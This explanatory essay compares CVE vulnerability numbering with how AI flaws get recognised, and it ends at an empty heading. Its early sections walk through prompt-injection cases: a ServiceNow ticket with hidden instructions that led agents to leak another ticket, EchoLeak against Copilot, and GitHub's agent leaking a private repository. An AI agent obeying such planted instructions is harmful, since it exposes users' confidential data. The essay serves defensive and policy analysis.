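# Who decides that an AI flaw is real: lessons from software vulnerability numbering

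## What does it mean to declare a flaw real?

When a computer system does something harmful or unexpected, somebody has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw, what to call it, how serious it is and who should deal with it. In software security, the international CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has done part of this work since 1999 by giving publicly known security flaws a shared identifier. AI has no equally established system. The CVE Program covers some failures of AI systems, while the companies that build the systems, the organisations that keep databases of AI incidents, and regulators decide on others, often by different standards.

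ServiceNow, a US company whose platform runs help desks and other internal work for large organisations, faced such a decision in 2025. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents, programs built on a language model that can read and change records on their own. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security firm AppOmni, found a way to make them leak confidential data. In the test AppOmni describes, Costello set up a user who could file support tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description field. The instructions told any agent reading the ticket to copy into it the text of a second ticket, which the user had no right to open, and to use other agents if it could not do so alone. An administrator then ran a harmless ticket-sorting agent, which brought in another agent that could edit records, and the confidential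 text appeared in the attacker's ticket. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. ServiceNow's protection against it was switched on throughout the test.

Default settings made the attack possible. ServiceNow's standard language models let agents find one another, and the platform grouped agents on the same channel into one team and marked each newly published agent as discoverable. The agents also ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the user who had planted the text. When Costello reported this, ServiceNow's security staff replied that the behaviour was intended, and the company clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as alarmed because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Costello and ServiceNow therefore agreed on the facts and that the behaviour was expected, which left open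 whether expected behaviour that leaks a confidential ticket is a flaw.

Costello also found a flaw in the same product that let an outsider impersonate any user without logging in. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed it on most of the systems it hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026). In January 2026 the company published an official entry, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), which credits Costello and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. CyberScoop reported the two findings side by side, but AppOmni's account of the first gives no CVE number or score.

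### Four decisions in one word

Declaring a flaw real involves up to four decisions: that the flaw exists, that it is a single flaw, distinct from those already known, with its own name, how severe it is, and who must act, whether by rewriting code, changing a setting or installing an update. These decisions are easy to confuse because one company often makes most of them at once. ServiceNow, for example, decided that the impersonation flaw existed, gave it its number and set its severity score.

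Even there, other parties had a role. Two days after ServiceNow published the record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment. CISA knew of no exploitation, but it judged that the attack could be automated and that its technical impact was "total". ServiceNow could update the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install the fix themselves.

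A company can also accept that a flaw exists and still refuse to pay a bounty, the usual reward for reporting one. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that Google's list of "known issues" for its AI coding tool Antigravity included data theft and code execution by prompt injection. Google was working on fixes, he noted, but researchers who reported these problems could not claim a bounty.

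In July 2026 the security firm Noma Labs used a politely worded public post to make GitHub's AI agent publish the contents of a private code repository. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, Noma named the flaw itself, without waiting for an official identifier, and said that no change to the code could fix it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* put more emphasis on a workflow with too many permissions. Disputes over whether a flaw exists are often about who should do the work of addressing it. Here, the customer who granted the permissions has to act if the problem is a bad configuration, while GitHub has to act if it is a weakness in the agent.

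### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard, incident

The vocabulary does not settle disputes over whether a flaw is real, partly because different professions built it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common way to report AI flaws, defines four terms. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper defines *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference it gives is that safety engineers speak of hazards, while security professionals speak of vulnerabilities when they deal with threats to software.

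The CVE Program's glossary defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). It also includes conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw in a way that is close to this second part, but does not limit it to security. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user, with no attacker involved. If the developer's policy forbids such advice, the tendency to give it is a flaw. It becomes an incident once someone follows the advice and is harmed, but it would not normally be a vulnerability in the CVE sense.

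All four terms depend on a policy, directly or indirectly, so whoever writes the policy partly decides what counts as a flaw. In the ServiceNow case, two policies could apply. The leak violated the customer's access rules, which barred the low-privileged user from reading the second ticket. But ServiceNow's design let agents act with the administrator's privileges, so under that policy the agents worked as intended.

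Documentation can also affect whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), default settings should count as vulnerabilities if they lead to surprising or under-documented security behaviour, but may be exempt if they are consistently well documented and widely known. A vendor that responds to a report by improving its manual, as ServiceNow did, therefore weakens the case for calling the behaviour a vulnerability without changing the code.

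This power has limits. The same rules favour treating a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, however well the vendor documents it. The word "implicit" also lets outsiders argue from what users reasonably expect, whatever the vendor has written. An event that causes harm or loss counts as an incident even if it breaks no policy.

### Who decides what in software

In software, separate institutions and tools handle different parts of the four decisions. The CVE Program deals with existence and identity. It authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of them vendors, to judge whether a vulnerability exists and to issue an identifier such as CVE-2025-12420, with a public record describing it. To decide whether two problems are one vulnerability or two, a CNA mainly asks whether someone could fix each without fixing the other. A CNA that cannot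 reach a clear decision about whether a vulnerability exists should lean towards assigning an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue under a common name. An identifier is therefore somewhat weaker than a finding that a vulnerability exists. CNAs should assign one whether or not a fix is available.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) helps establish a flaw's identity by listing types of weakness. A CWE number refers to a kind of mistake found in many products, while a CVE ID refers to one vulnerability in particular products. ServiceNow filed its impersonation flaw under CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That label arguably also fits the agents that ran with an administrator's powers, which suggests that having a category available does little to make a vendor use it.

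Severity usually takes the form of a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers fixed questions about whether an attack works over a network, whether it needs a password or a victim's click, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into the score, so whoever answers the questions decides the severity, and people answer them differently. EchoLeak is a 2025 flaw that let outsiders extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 9.3, or "critical". Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, from a commercial vulnerability tracker, lists it at 7.5, or "high".

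The lower score, 7.5, is the sum of 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for ease of exploitation. It applies if the attacker can read data but not alter any, and the damage stays within the component that has the flaw. If the scorer assumes instead that the attacker can alter a little data and that the damage spreads to other components, the same formula gives 9.3. The two listings also differ on the type of weakness, which is CWE-77 (command injection) in one and the broader CWE-74 (injection in general) in the other. According to the entry at GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, Microsoft assigned the CVE ID and CISA added a separate assessment.

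NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where it adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Until April 2026, it aimed to score every vulnerability itself, even when the CNA had already done so, which gave users a second opinion on severity. NIST added information to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020, and it announced that it would no longer routinely score vulnerabilities that the CNA had already scored (NIST, 2026). Unless a user requests a score from NIST, the CNA's score is now often the only one, and the CNA is sometimes the vendor of the affected product.

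CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV), which dates from 2021, affects who must act on a flaw. CISA adds a vulnerability based on evidence that attackers are using it, not on its apparent severity. On 1 June 2026, it added a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic Server that has a 2024 number, according to an alert republished by Cal Poly (2026). A vulnerability can thus be numbered long before CISA's directives give federal civilian agencies a deadline for dealing with it.

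### What follows from recognition

The most immediate effect is that software can check for the flaw automatically. A CVE record lists affected products and versions in machine-readable form. ServiceNow's, for instance, covers older releases of two components, Now Assist AI Agents and the Virtual Agent API. Scanning tools compare such lists with what an organisation has installed and raise an alert when they find a match, so the problem reaches security teams that would never read a researcher's blog post.

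For US federal agencies, recognition can also create a legal duty. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires them to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. According to ExecutiveGov, the urgency depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attacker would gain. CISA had assessed the last two in its addition to the ServiceNow record. The deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a blog summary of the directive. Agencies check the KEV criterion by CVE ID, so a flaw without one cannot meet it, even if many attackers are using the flaw.

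The duties also apply to some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, warns that contractors may find similar requirements in their contracts.

Money and reputation are also at stake. A report that a company accepts may earn its finder a bounty, while the company may have to pay for engineering work and face bad press. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* includes a section headed "Biggest bug ever?", which a vendor would be unlikely to call a flaw it had reported and fixed. A vendor therefore has some reason to prefer "works as intended", and a researcher has some reason to prefer "vulnerability". AppOmni, for example, sells a monitoring product for the kind of attack that Costello demonstrated.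 These incentives don't make either side wrong about a particular case, but they explain why the two sides contest who gets to decide.

ServiceNow's response to the agent attack left customers to protect themselves. AppOmni advised them to make powerful agents wait for human approval, separate agents into teams with narrow tasks, and monitor what they did. Without a CVE ID to match, a scanner that relies on CVE records would not have alerted customers to the need for these changes.

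## How does a software vulnerability get its official number?

In the 1990s, security tools could not match flaws by number because each tool had its own names for them. MITRE, a US non-profit that provides technical support to the government, ran scanners and intrusion detectors from many vendors on its own network and struggled to combine their results. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes a flaw from 1991 that let attackers into NFS, a file-sharing system, by guessing the identifiers of files. One database listed it as "nfs-guess" and a scanner as "NFS file handle guessing check", while a public advisory covered it along with other flaws under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". It was also hard to count NFS flaws, since a search of one database returned 20 entries and a search of another returned 4.

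Mann and Christey, who both worked at MITRE, proposed a public list that would do nothing but give each known vulnerability a single name. They left out a classification scheme because experts did not agree on one, and pointed out that chemists had a plain list of elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev published the periodic table. Baker, Christey and colleagues explained in *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (1999) that a shared list also saves work. Linking N databases directly to one another takes on the order of N² mappings, while linking each of them to a shared list takes only N. With ten databases, a shared list reduces the number of links from 45 to 10.

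MITRE set up an Editorial Board of toolmakers, academics and other security specialists to decide what belonged on the list. The Board first met in May 1999. A Candidate Naming Authority gave each new problem a temporary number with the prefix CAN, such as CAN-1999-0345. Board members discussed the candidate and voted on it, and the moderator, Christey, issued the final decision. If the Board accepted the candidate, the prefix changed to CVE. The public list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

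Baker and colleagues mentioned a concern that voting would cause delays, but answered that accuracy mattered more than speed and that people could use the candidate number while the Board deliberated. In November 1999, the CVE Program (1999) suggested wording for security advisories that told readers the number was temporary until the Board validated it. An identifier could therefore circulate before anyone had decided that the flaw was real.

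CNA now stands for CVE Numbering Authority, and a CNA can add an entry to the list without a Board vote. Voting on every entry would hardly be feasible today. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports 48,171 entries for 2025, and *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports more than 67,000 for 2026 by 18 September, or over 250 a day.

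The CVE Program had 24 CNAs in 2016. By September 2021 it had 184, of which 166 were vendors or software projects, according to its *CVE Numbering Authorities*. Infosecurity Magazine reports 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026. If vendors and software projects still make up roughly the same share, delegation has mostly meant handing decisions to the organisations that make the products.

### Who can overrule whom

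Each CNA answers to a Root, an organisation that recruits, trains and oversees CNAs. The CVE Program names two top-level Roots, MITRE and CISA, which each head a branch. MITRE's branch includes Roots run by Google, Red Hat and Spain's INCIBE. In November 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became a Root under MITRE. ENISA says that by August 2026 it oversaw 20 CNAs, eight of which had moved from MITRE.

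A Council of Roots can settle matters that affect more than one branch. The CVE Board oversees the whole program and approves its rules, while the Secretariat runs the infrastructure and supports the Board. A CNA of last resort issues identifiers when no other CNA covers a product, or when a Root directs it to.

The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They divide the main decisions as follows:

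| Decision | Who decides first | Who can overrule or step in |
|---|---|---|
| Which products a CNA covers | The CNA, with approval from its Root or top-level Root and from the Secretariat | The Root, top-level Root or Council of Roots, and finally the Board |
| Whether a public flaw is a vulnerability | The CNA with the most appropriate scope | The Root, if the CNA refuses to assign an identifier or does not reply |
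| Which of several CNAs assigns the identifier | The CNAs among themselves | The lowest body that oversees them all |
| When to publish a record | The CNA | The Root, which can have a CNA of last resort publish it |
| Whether to make an urgent correction to a record | The CNA | The top-level Root, through the Secretariat |
| Whether a CNA keeps its status | The Root, which reviews serious or repeated breaches | The Board, which can revoke the status |
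| Whether to allow an exception to the rules | The Board | Nobody |

Except in formal disputes, which have their own procedure, the Board deals with rules, scopes and membership, not individual flaws. Roots have more say over individual flaws, but a Root that disagrees with a vendor has another CNA issue the identifier instead of ordering the vendor to do so.

According to the CVE Program's *MITRE Corporation*, MITRE is the program's Secretariat, a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort, and in that last role it reports to itself as top-level Root. When a researcher contests a vendor's refusal in MITRE's branch, MITRE may therefore both rule on the complaint and issue the number.

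### Scope and judgement

An organisation that wants to become a CNA must define its scope, the vulnerabilities to which it will assign identifiers. A vendor can leave out some of its products, but it cannot submit only a list of exclusions. Security firms that act as CNAs should cover only flaws they have researched or coordinated, and should leave out any within another CNA's more specific scope. From the moment it joins, a vendor therefore has the first opportunity to assign identifiers to any flaws reported in its own products. The rules list this among the benefits of becoming a CNA.

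When a report arrives, the CNA decides whether it describes a vulnerability. The problem must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Stealing a computer does not count, and neither does flooding a service with traffic until it goes offline. A product can become vulnerable even if its code stays the same, for example when faster computers make its encryption easy to break.

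Under Rule 4.1.1, if a vendor determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, since the rules use "must" for obligations. There is no matching recommendation to agree when a vendor denies a vulnerability. The rules contain no explanation for the difference, but a vendor that admits a flaw usually does so against its own interest, which makes an admission better evidence than a denial.

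Other CNAs may therefore disagree with a vendor's denial, but they often cannot assign an identifier themselves, because a CNA must not assign identifiers outside its scope and the vendor usually has the first opportunity to assign one.

Rule 4.4 leaves many of the hard questions to the CNA's judgement, including how much evidence is enough, how many vulnerabilities a report contains and whether the potential harm is significant. For decisions that call for unusual judgement, the CNA should consult others, such as other CNAs or its Root. Under Rule 4.4.3, a CNA should assign an identifier if it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort. This restricts the CNA's discretion less than it seems to, because only the CNA knows whether it is unsure. The rule does not apply to a vendor acting as a CNA if it is confident that its product works as intended.

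When CNAs number doubtful cases, the results can change the rules. Under rule 4.4.4, the program must consider whether to update its guidance if a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue.

### The right of first refusal

Anyone who wants an identifier must first go to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, which has the right of first refusal. Some vendors accept reports only through channels that restrict what a researcher may publish. Since August 2026, rule 3.2.4.2 has required every CNA to offer a way to request identifiers without terms that interfere with assigning them and publishing records. A CNA that offers no such channel effectively waives first refusal. The researcher can then ask another CNA, or the researcher's own organisation can assign the identifier if it is a CNA with appropriate scope. The CVE Program's 2024 rules had no such waiver.

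If a vendor refuses to assign an identifier, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw at 09:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 and asks the vendor for an identifier at the same time. If the vendor has not replied 72 hours later, at 09:00 on Thursday 8 October, the Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root finds that it is, it must direct a CNA of last resort, or another CNA with appropriate scope, to assign an identifier. The identifier is due within 72 hours of the Root learning of the vendor's refusal or silence. If the Root learns at once, the deadline is 09:00 on Sunday 11 October, six days after publication.

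The process can go faster. If the vendor refuses on Monday afternoon, the researcher does not have to wait until Thursday. If the vendor has already announced that it will not assign identifiers for such flaws, the researcher can skip the first 72 hours.

The process can also take longer. The Root's 72 hours start only when it becomes aware of the problem, and the rules do not specify who has to inform it or how soon. If the researcher complains to the Root on the morning of Monday 12 October, the deadline moves to Thursday 15 October. The rules also leave a gap when a vendor replies without deciding. The Root steps in after a refusal or silence, but if the vendor sends a message on Wednesday promising an answer later, a literal reading of the rules leaves the decision with the vendor. The vendor still has a general duty to respond to requests in a "timely manner".

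As a CNA of last resort, MITRE handles a request that a vendor has refused like any other and ranks it among all its pending submissions, so it may not meet the 72-hour deadline unless the queue is short or it puts such requests near the front. The rules set no specific penalty for a Root that misses the deadline. In September 2026 CISA proposed measuring how quickly the program makes governance decisions, but Mascellino reports that CISA set no targets or deadlines for its proposed measures.

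The researcher has a weaker position if the flaw is still private. Under rule 4.2.1.3, if the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the researcher goes to the dispute procedure, and the Root does not have to decide within 72 hours. If the vendor accepts the vulnerability but chooses not to number it, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign an identifier and publish the record, or can assign one directly if the researcher is a CNA with appropriate scope. Under the 2024 rules, both kinds of refusal went to the dispute procedure. The current rule does not mention a vendor that fails to reply about a private flaw, so the researcher can rely only on the general duty to respond in a timely manner.

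These rules give a frustrated researcher a reason to publish, because publication triggers the deadlines. But publication also reveals the flaw to attackers, possibly before the vendor has a fix. The CVE Program takes no side on this trade-off and lets its members follow their own disclosure policies.

### The CNA of last resort

Many products have no CNA of their own. MITRE, as the CNA of last resort, handles vulnerabilities that no other CNA covers, except those that belong to CISA's branch. The vendor or whoever found the flaw can request a number. The requester must identify the affected product, categorise the problem and express a good-faith belief that the vulnerability is valid and not already numbered. Before publishing a record, MITRE checks "to the extent practical" for reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists.

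MITRE can also assign an identifier for a product that another CNA covers if someone successfully disputes that CNA's refusal to assign one. MITRE says this is common when vendors operate a "bug bar", a threshold of risk below which they do not assign identifiers. Such a vendor may accept that a weakness exists but consider it too minor to number.

Some researchers prefer to go to MITRE because it has no commercial interest in the product, but MITRE has limited time for each request. It tries to cover many vulnerabilities and does not examine each in depth, partly because it takes an outsider a lot of work to establish a flaw's severity and type. It leaves coordination to the researcher and the vendor, and the rules allow a CNA of last resort to skip notifying vendors that are not CNAs. A vendor may therefore learn of a record only after publication. MITRE reports that disputes are more common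 after publication than before, and that they can arise when a vendor had no process for handling security reports or when communication broke down.

MITRE attributes much of the strain it faced in 2026 to expanded AI capabilities. It plans to collect better information in the initial request, automate more of that work and use new technology to help sort claims. Faster processing would help researchers whom vendors turn away, but a cursory check makes it easier for a mistaken claim to get a number.

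### Publishing the record

A CNA can reserve an identifier and give it to the researcher before anyone announces the flaw, so that the announcement can include it. Once the CNA has made the identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If it misses the 72-hour limit, its Root can direct a CNA of last resort to publish instead. If someone else reveals the identifier first, the 72-hour limit is only a recommendation. Anyone can report a missing record through the CVE Program's website, and once the identifier has been public for 24 hours, the Secretariat can name the responsible CNA.

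The record can be short. It needs a description, at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the vulnerability, and a link to public information about it. The type may be missing at first if the CNA has not worked it out. The rules do not require a severity score, so a flaw can have an official number before anyone has decided how serious it is.

After publication, the CNA that owns the record can correct it, split it into several or merge it with another. It can also reject the record if it explains why, for instance because it has concluded that no vulnerability exists. When a Root has someone other than the vendor assign the identifier, the Root may also transfer ownership of the record, which takes these powers away from the vendor.

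## What happens when the vendor judges its own product?

Some software makers became CNAs because they objected to CVE IDs that others had assigned to their products. The curl project, which makes a free tool that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, joined in about 2024. In his 2026 blog post *a CVE dispute*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, summed up the benefit as "No more bogus CVEs." In an online thread that Stenberg started under the username bagder, a developer of OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, said that researchers whose reports OpenVPN had rejected got CVE IDs from MITRE instead. One report concerned a control interface that is off by default and is dangerous only if the user turns it on, puts it on a public internet address and doesn't require a password. OpenVPN considered this a matter for its documentation, and it too became a CNA.

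Vendors know their own code, so they can often tell quickly whether an attack is possible. They also deal with people who want a CVE ID as a credential. A maintainer of fwupd, a tool for updating firmware, complained in the same thread that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". OpenVPN leaves finders' names out of its CVE records to discourage this. AI has made weak reports easier to produce. According to *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), a post by JFrog, which sells security tools, curl ended its bug bounty after a flood of AI-written reports that looked plausible but described no real security problem.

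Stenberg also argues that every CVE ID creates work for people outside the curl project. He estimates that about thirty billion copies of curl's library are in use, so each new ID prompts checks and updates by security teams all over the world, and the project does none of that work. It rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical. A few are unofficially rated "lower than LOW" because an attack would need such an unlikely chain of events, and the project doesn't give those a CVE ID.

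The Linux kernel's developers, who also run a CNA, do nearly the opposite. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, wrote in the thread that they were "giving out 13 CVEs a day". That is about 4,700 a year, or roughly a tenth of the entries Infosecurity Magazine counted for the whole CVE Program in 2025. He estimates that about 99% of the kernel's numbered fixes are public fixes for bugs already public.

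Neither project can know how everyone uses its code. The curl team leaves out flaws that it thinks nobody will meet in practice, while the kernel team assigns numbers to far more and in effect leaves users to work out which ones matter to them. The kernel's count is evidence that not every vendor with this power will use it to hide flaws. But a security team that gets 13 new kernel entries a day could easily overlook a serious one.

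Maintainers can also be wrong about how people use their code. A researcher found that "ip", a popular JavaScript package, could misreport whether an internet address was public or private (CVE-2023-42282). The maintainer called the security impact "rather dubious", because programs would rarely pass the package an address that a stranger had supplied. Users replied with scenarios in which the bug could do harm, and others posted examples of real software that it left open to attack, according to JFrog. The maintainer archived the project over the incident.

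### When a small risk becomes no vulnerability

The curl project received its first formal dispute as a CNA on 10 February 2026. The dispute concerned a bug in how curl checks that a secure site's certificate covers the name in the address. Curl wrongly accepted a certificate for *.example.com when the address began with a dot, as in https://.example.com/. The domain name system does not allow such names, so someone would first have to add one to a file on the victim's computer or do something similar. The attacker would then need to run an impostor server with a matching certificate. The project fixed the bug on 8 December 2025, added tests for it and decided not to assign a CVE ID.

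The researcher who had reported the issue took the case to MITRE. According to daniel.haxx.se, MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, and got almost the same answer each time. On 24 June, after 134 days, MITRE agreed with curl.

Stenberg's post treats the bug as a risk too small to deserve a number. But MITRE's verdict quoted curl as saying that the bug "is not considered a security vulnerability", so a judgement about how serious the bug was had become a judgement about whether it was a vulnerability at all. Since August 2026 this difference has mattered for flaws that are still private, because the researcher has to open a dispute only if the vendor denies the vulnerability. A vendor with a threshold like curl's therefore has a reason to say that no vulnerability exists.

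### Fixing a flaw in silence

If a vendor's own staff find a flaw, the vendor can also fix it in a routine update without telling anyone. This breaks no obligation under the CVE Program's current rules. The rules recommend that a CNA disclose and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the vendor need to act on it or assess their risk, but the vendor judges which harms are significant. The rules also forbid a CNA from numbering a flaw that nobody is going to make public.

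Alec Summers of MITRE told CyberScoop that there are "plenty of things in the ecosystem" to stop CNAs from hiding vulnerabilities, and pointed to the dispute policy. He gave the example of a researcher whose finding the vendor denies. The policy depends on someone outside the vendor knowing about the flaw, and if the vendor fixes it silently, there may be no such person.

Safeguards against a vendor misjudging its own product can work where they exist. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which a vendor, acting as a CNA, at first did not consider a reported problem a vulnerability. A second CNA complained to MITRE on the researcher's behalf. MITRE put the two in contact, and the second CNA eventually published the record itself.

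The minutes of that meeting also show the Board reading the 72-hour deadline for assigning an identifier in a way that favours vendors. On its reading, the 72 hours start only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. Under the rules as written, the Root's 72 hours start when it learns of the vendor's refusal, and the August 2026 revision kept that wording. If the Board's reading prevails, a Root can take as long as it likes to decide whether a vulnerability exists before the 72 hours start.

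### Do vendors score their own flaws low?

A vendor that admits a flaw can still play down its severity or give no score. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) listed 242 of 469 CNAs as having supplied both a CVSS score and a weakness type in at least 98% of their recent records.

The NVD has compared some CNAs' scores with its own. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026), an NVD report dated 6 February, covers 40 records. Each CVSS score rests on eight answers, and GitHub and the NVD agreed on 245 of the 320 answers, or 76.6%. They differed on an average of nearly two answers per flaw. Another NVD report, from two weeks earlier, found agreement on 254 of 320, or 79.4%.

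Some of the disagreements are the kind a sceptic would expect. For CVE-2025-32379, GitHub's record described the attack as complex. The NVD's analyst found none of the obstacles that would justify this and changed the complexity to "low", which raises the score. For CVE-2024-30264, the analyst decided that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, which also raises the score. But two examples cannot establish a pattern. GitHub is also a poor test of vendor bias, because it mostly numbers flaws in open-source projects that other people maintain on its platform.

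People also score the same flaw differently at different times. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings from the first time. They had no product to protect, so self-interest does not explain their inconsistency.

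A gap between a vendor's score and the NVD's is therefore weak evidence of bias. Random disagreement should raise the vendor's score about as often as it lowers it, whereas self-interest should mostly lower it. A good test would check whether vendors' scores are usually lower than the NVD's, and ideally compare how the same organisation scores its own products and other people's. The agreement rates for GitHub do neither, so they show that scoring is inconsistent but not whether vendors tend to score their own products too low. Testing for bias is also getting harder, because the NVD no longer routinely publishes its own score alongside the vendor's.

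### How a dispute works

Anyone may dispute a decision about whether a vulnerability exists, the assignment of an identifier, or the content of a record. The parties should first try to settle the dispute themselves. If that fails, they must follow the CVE Program's dispute policy.

The CVE Program (2022) adopted the first version of the policy in September of that year. Under it, typical grounds for an objection were that a record was inaccurate, that it contained too little information for anyone to reproduce the flaw, or that the product was working as intended. The objector sent written reasons, with evidence, to the CNA responsible for the record, which had three business days to acknowledge them and another five to decide. The CNA could take longer if it told the parties, but if the extension went beyond 15 business days, the objector could go to the Root.

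If the CNA accepted the objection, it changed the record. If it did not, or if the objector disliked the change, the case could move up to the Root and then to the top-level Root, which repeated the same steps. The Council of Roots could then take the case and make a final decision. If it declined, the top-level Root's decision stood. A vendor that published a record on its own product was therefore the first to hear objections to that record.

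On 2 July 2025 the Board approved a revised policy, which took effect immediately. The CVE Program acknowledged that many people had found the old process complex and opaque. The revision clarified the guidelines and formally defined terms such as "adjudicator", the role MITRE played in curl's case.

Roots also publish their own procedures. Red Hat, which oversees a group of CNAs, hears complaints that a CNA has responded slowly, refused to assign an identifier or been late in filling in a record. If Red Hat assigns an identifier as a result, it must document the dispute in the record. A party that disagrees with Red Hat can appeal to MITRE, whose decision is final.

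A dispute over a published record can end with a correction, a disputed tag or a rejection. According to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast We Speak CVE, "rejected" is one of three states a record can be in, along with "reserved" and "published". "Disputed" is a temporary or indefinite tag on a record that stays published. Under the 2022 policy, a CNA of last resort added the tag if the objection was valid but the CNA would not change the record. It could also publish a record with the tag already attached if people agreed that a bug existed but not that it was a vulnerability.

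The CNA or the Secretariat has to explain the disagreement in the record. VulDB (2025), a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, tells objectors that it will quote or paraphrase their reasons and revoke an entry only if it is "entirely wrong".

A vulnerability record can be rejected even when the flaw is real. In December 2025, CVE-2025-66478 set off alerts about a critical flaw in Next.js, a framework for building websites. The record was soon rejected, though Next.js users were still in danger. Veracode's *Decoding CVE-2025-66478* explains that the record duplicated CVE-2025-55182, which covers the same flaw in React, the software Next.js depends on.

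### Why are so few records disputed?

The confusion over Next.js helped lead Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA, to count disputes. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), he went through the history of the CVE Program's public files and sorted records by the year in their identifiers.

| Year in the identifier | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication, without a dispute | Rejected after a dispute | Still disputed in January 2026 |
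|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 69 | 17 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 108 | 82 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 85 | 18 | 120 |

Only about 0.3% of the 2025 records were tagged as disputed. Of the 138 records that either still had the tag or had been rejected after a dispute, 18 (13%) were rejected. The rate was similar in 2023, at 12%, but it was 44% in 2024, which Beardsley calls an outlier without explaining it. Beardsley concludes that the tag does not doom a record. That fits 2023 and 2025, but in 2024 only 56% of disputed records avoided rejection.

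The years are not quite comparable. Beardsley ran the count on 7 January 2026, when some of the 2025 records were only weeks old, so there had been less time to object to them. The 2023 records were the oldest and had the highest share still in dispute, at 0.4%.

Beardsley offers three possible reasons disputes are so rare: the process may be so laborious that few people bother, CNAs may be conspiring to suppress disputes, or most records may be sound.

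There is good evidence that the dispute process is laborious. The CVE Program has admitted this, and participants at the January 2026 CVE Board meeting agreed that handling disputes by email between organisations was inefficient and made cases hard to track. GitHub's *How to request a change to a CVE record* says the rules set time limits for assigning identifiers and publishing records, but none for changing a record. Curl's dispute took 134 days even though the vendor had answered and the discussion was public. If effort were the main obstacle, the simpler July 2025 policy should eventually bring more disputes, but the 2025 records are too recent to tell.

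The large number of records rejected before publication, which nearly tripled in 2025, does not necessarily indicate a conspiracy. Beardsley attributes these rejections to housekeeping, for example when a CNA reserves an identifier and then discovers a duplicate. The rules support this explanation, since they require CNAs to reject identifiers they do not use. But a vendor can keep a disagreement out of these figures without a conspiracy. If it refuses to assign an identifier and its Root agrees, there is no record to tag, so the count misses the disagreement. Curl's dispute does not appear in the audit.

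The dispute rate is probably low in large part because most records are sound, but also because of who writes them. Vendors are the most likely to object to a record, and many records now come from vendors themselves. Stenberg advised fwupd's maintainer to become a CNA because the system pushes projects to "police their own backyards". Each project that follows this advice removes a source of disputed records, whether its decisions are good or bad. We would therefore expect a low dispute rate if vendors judged their products well, but also if they turned down inconvenient reports and few researchers had the patience to appeal.

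### Ray: an open door by design

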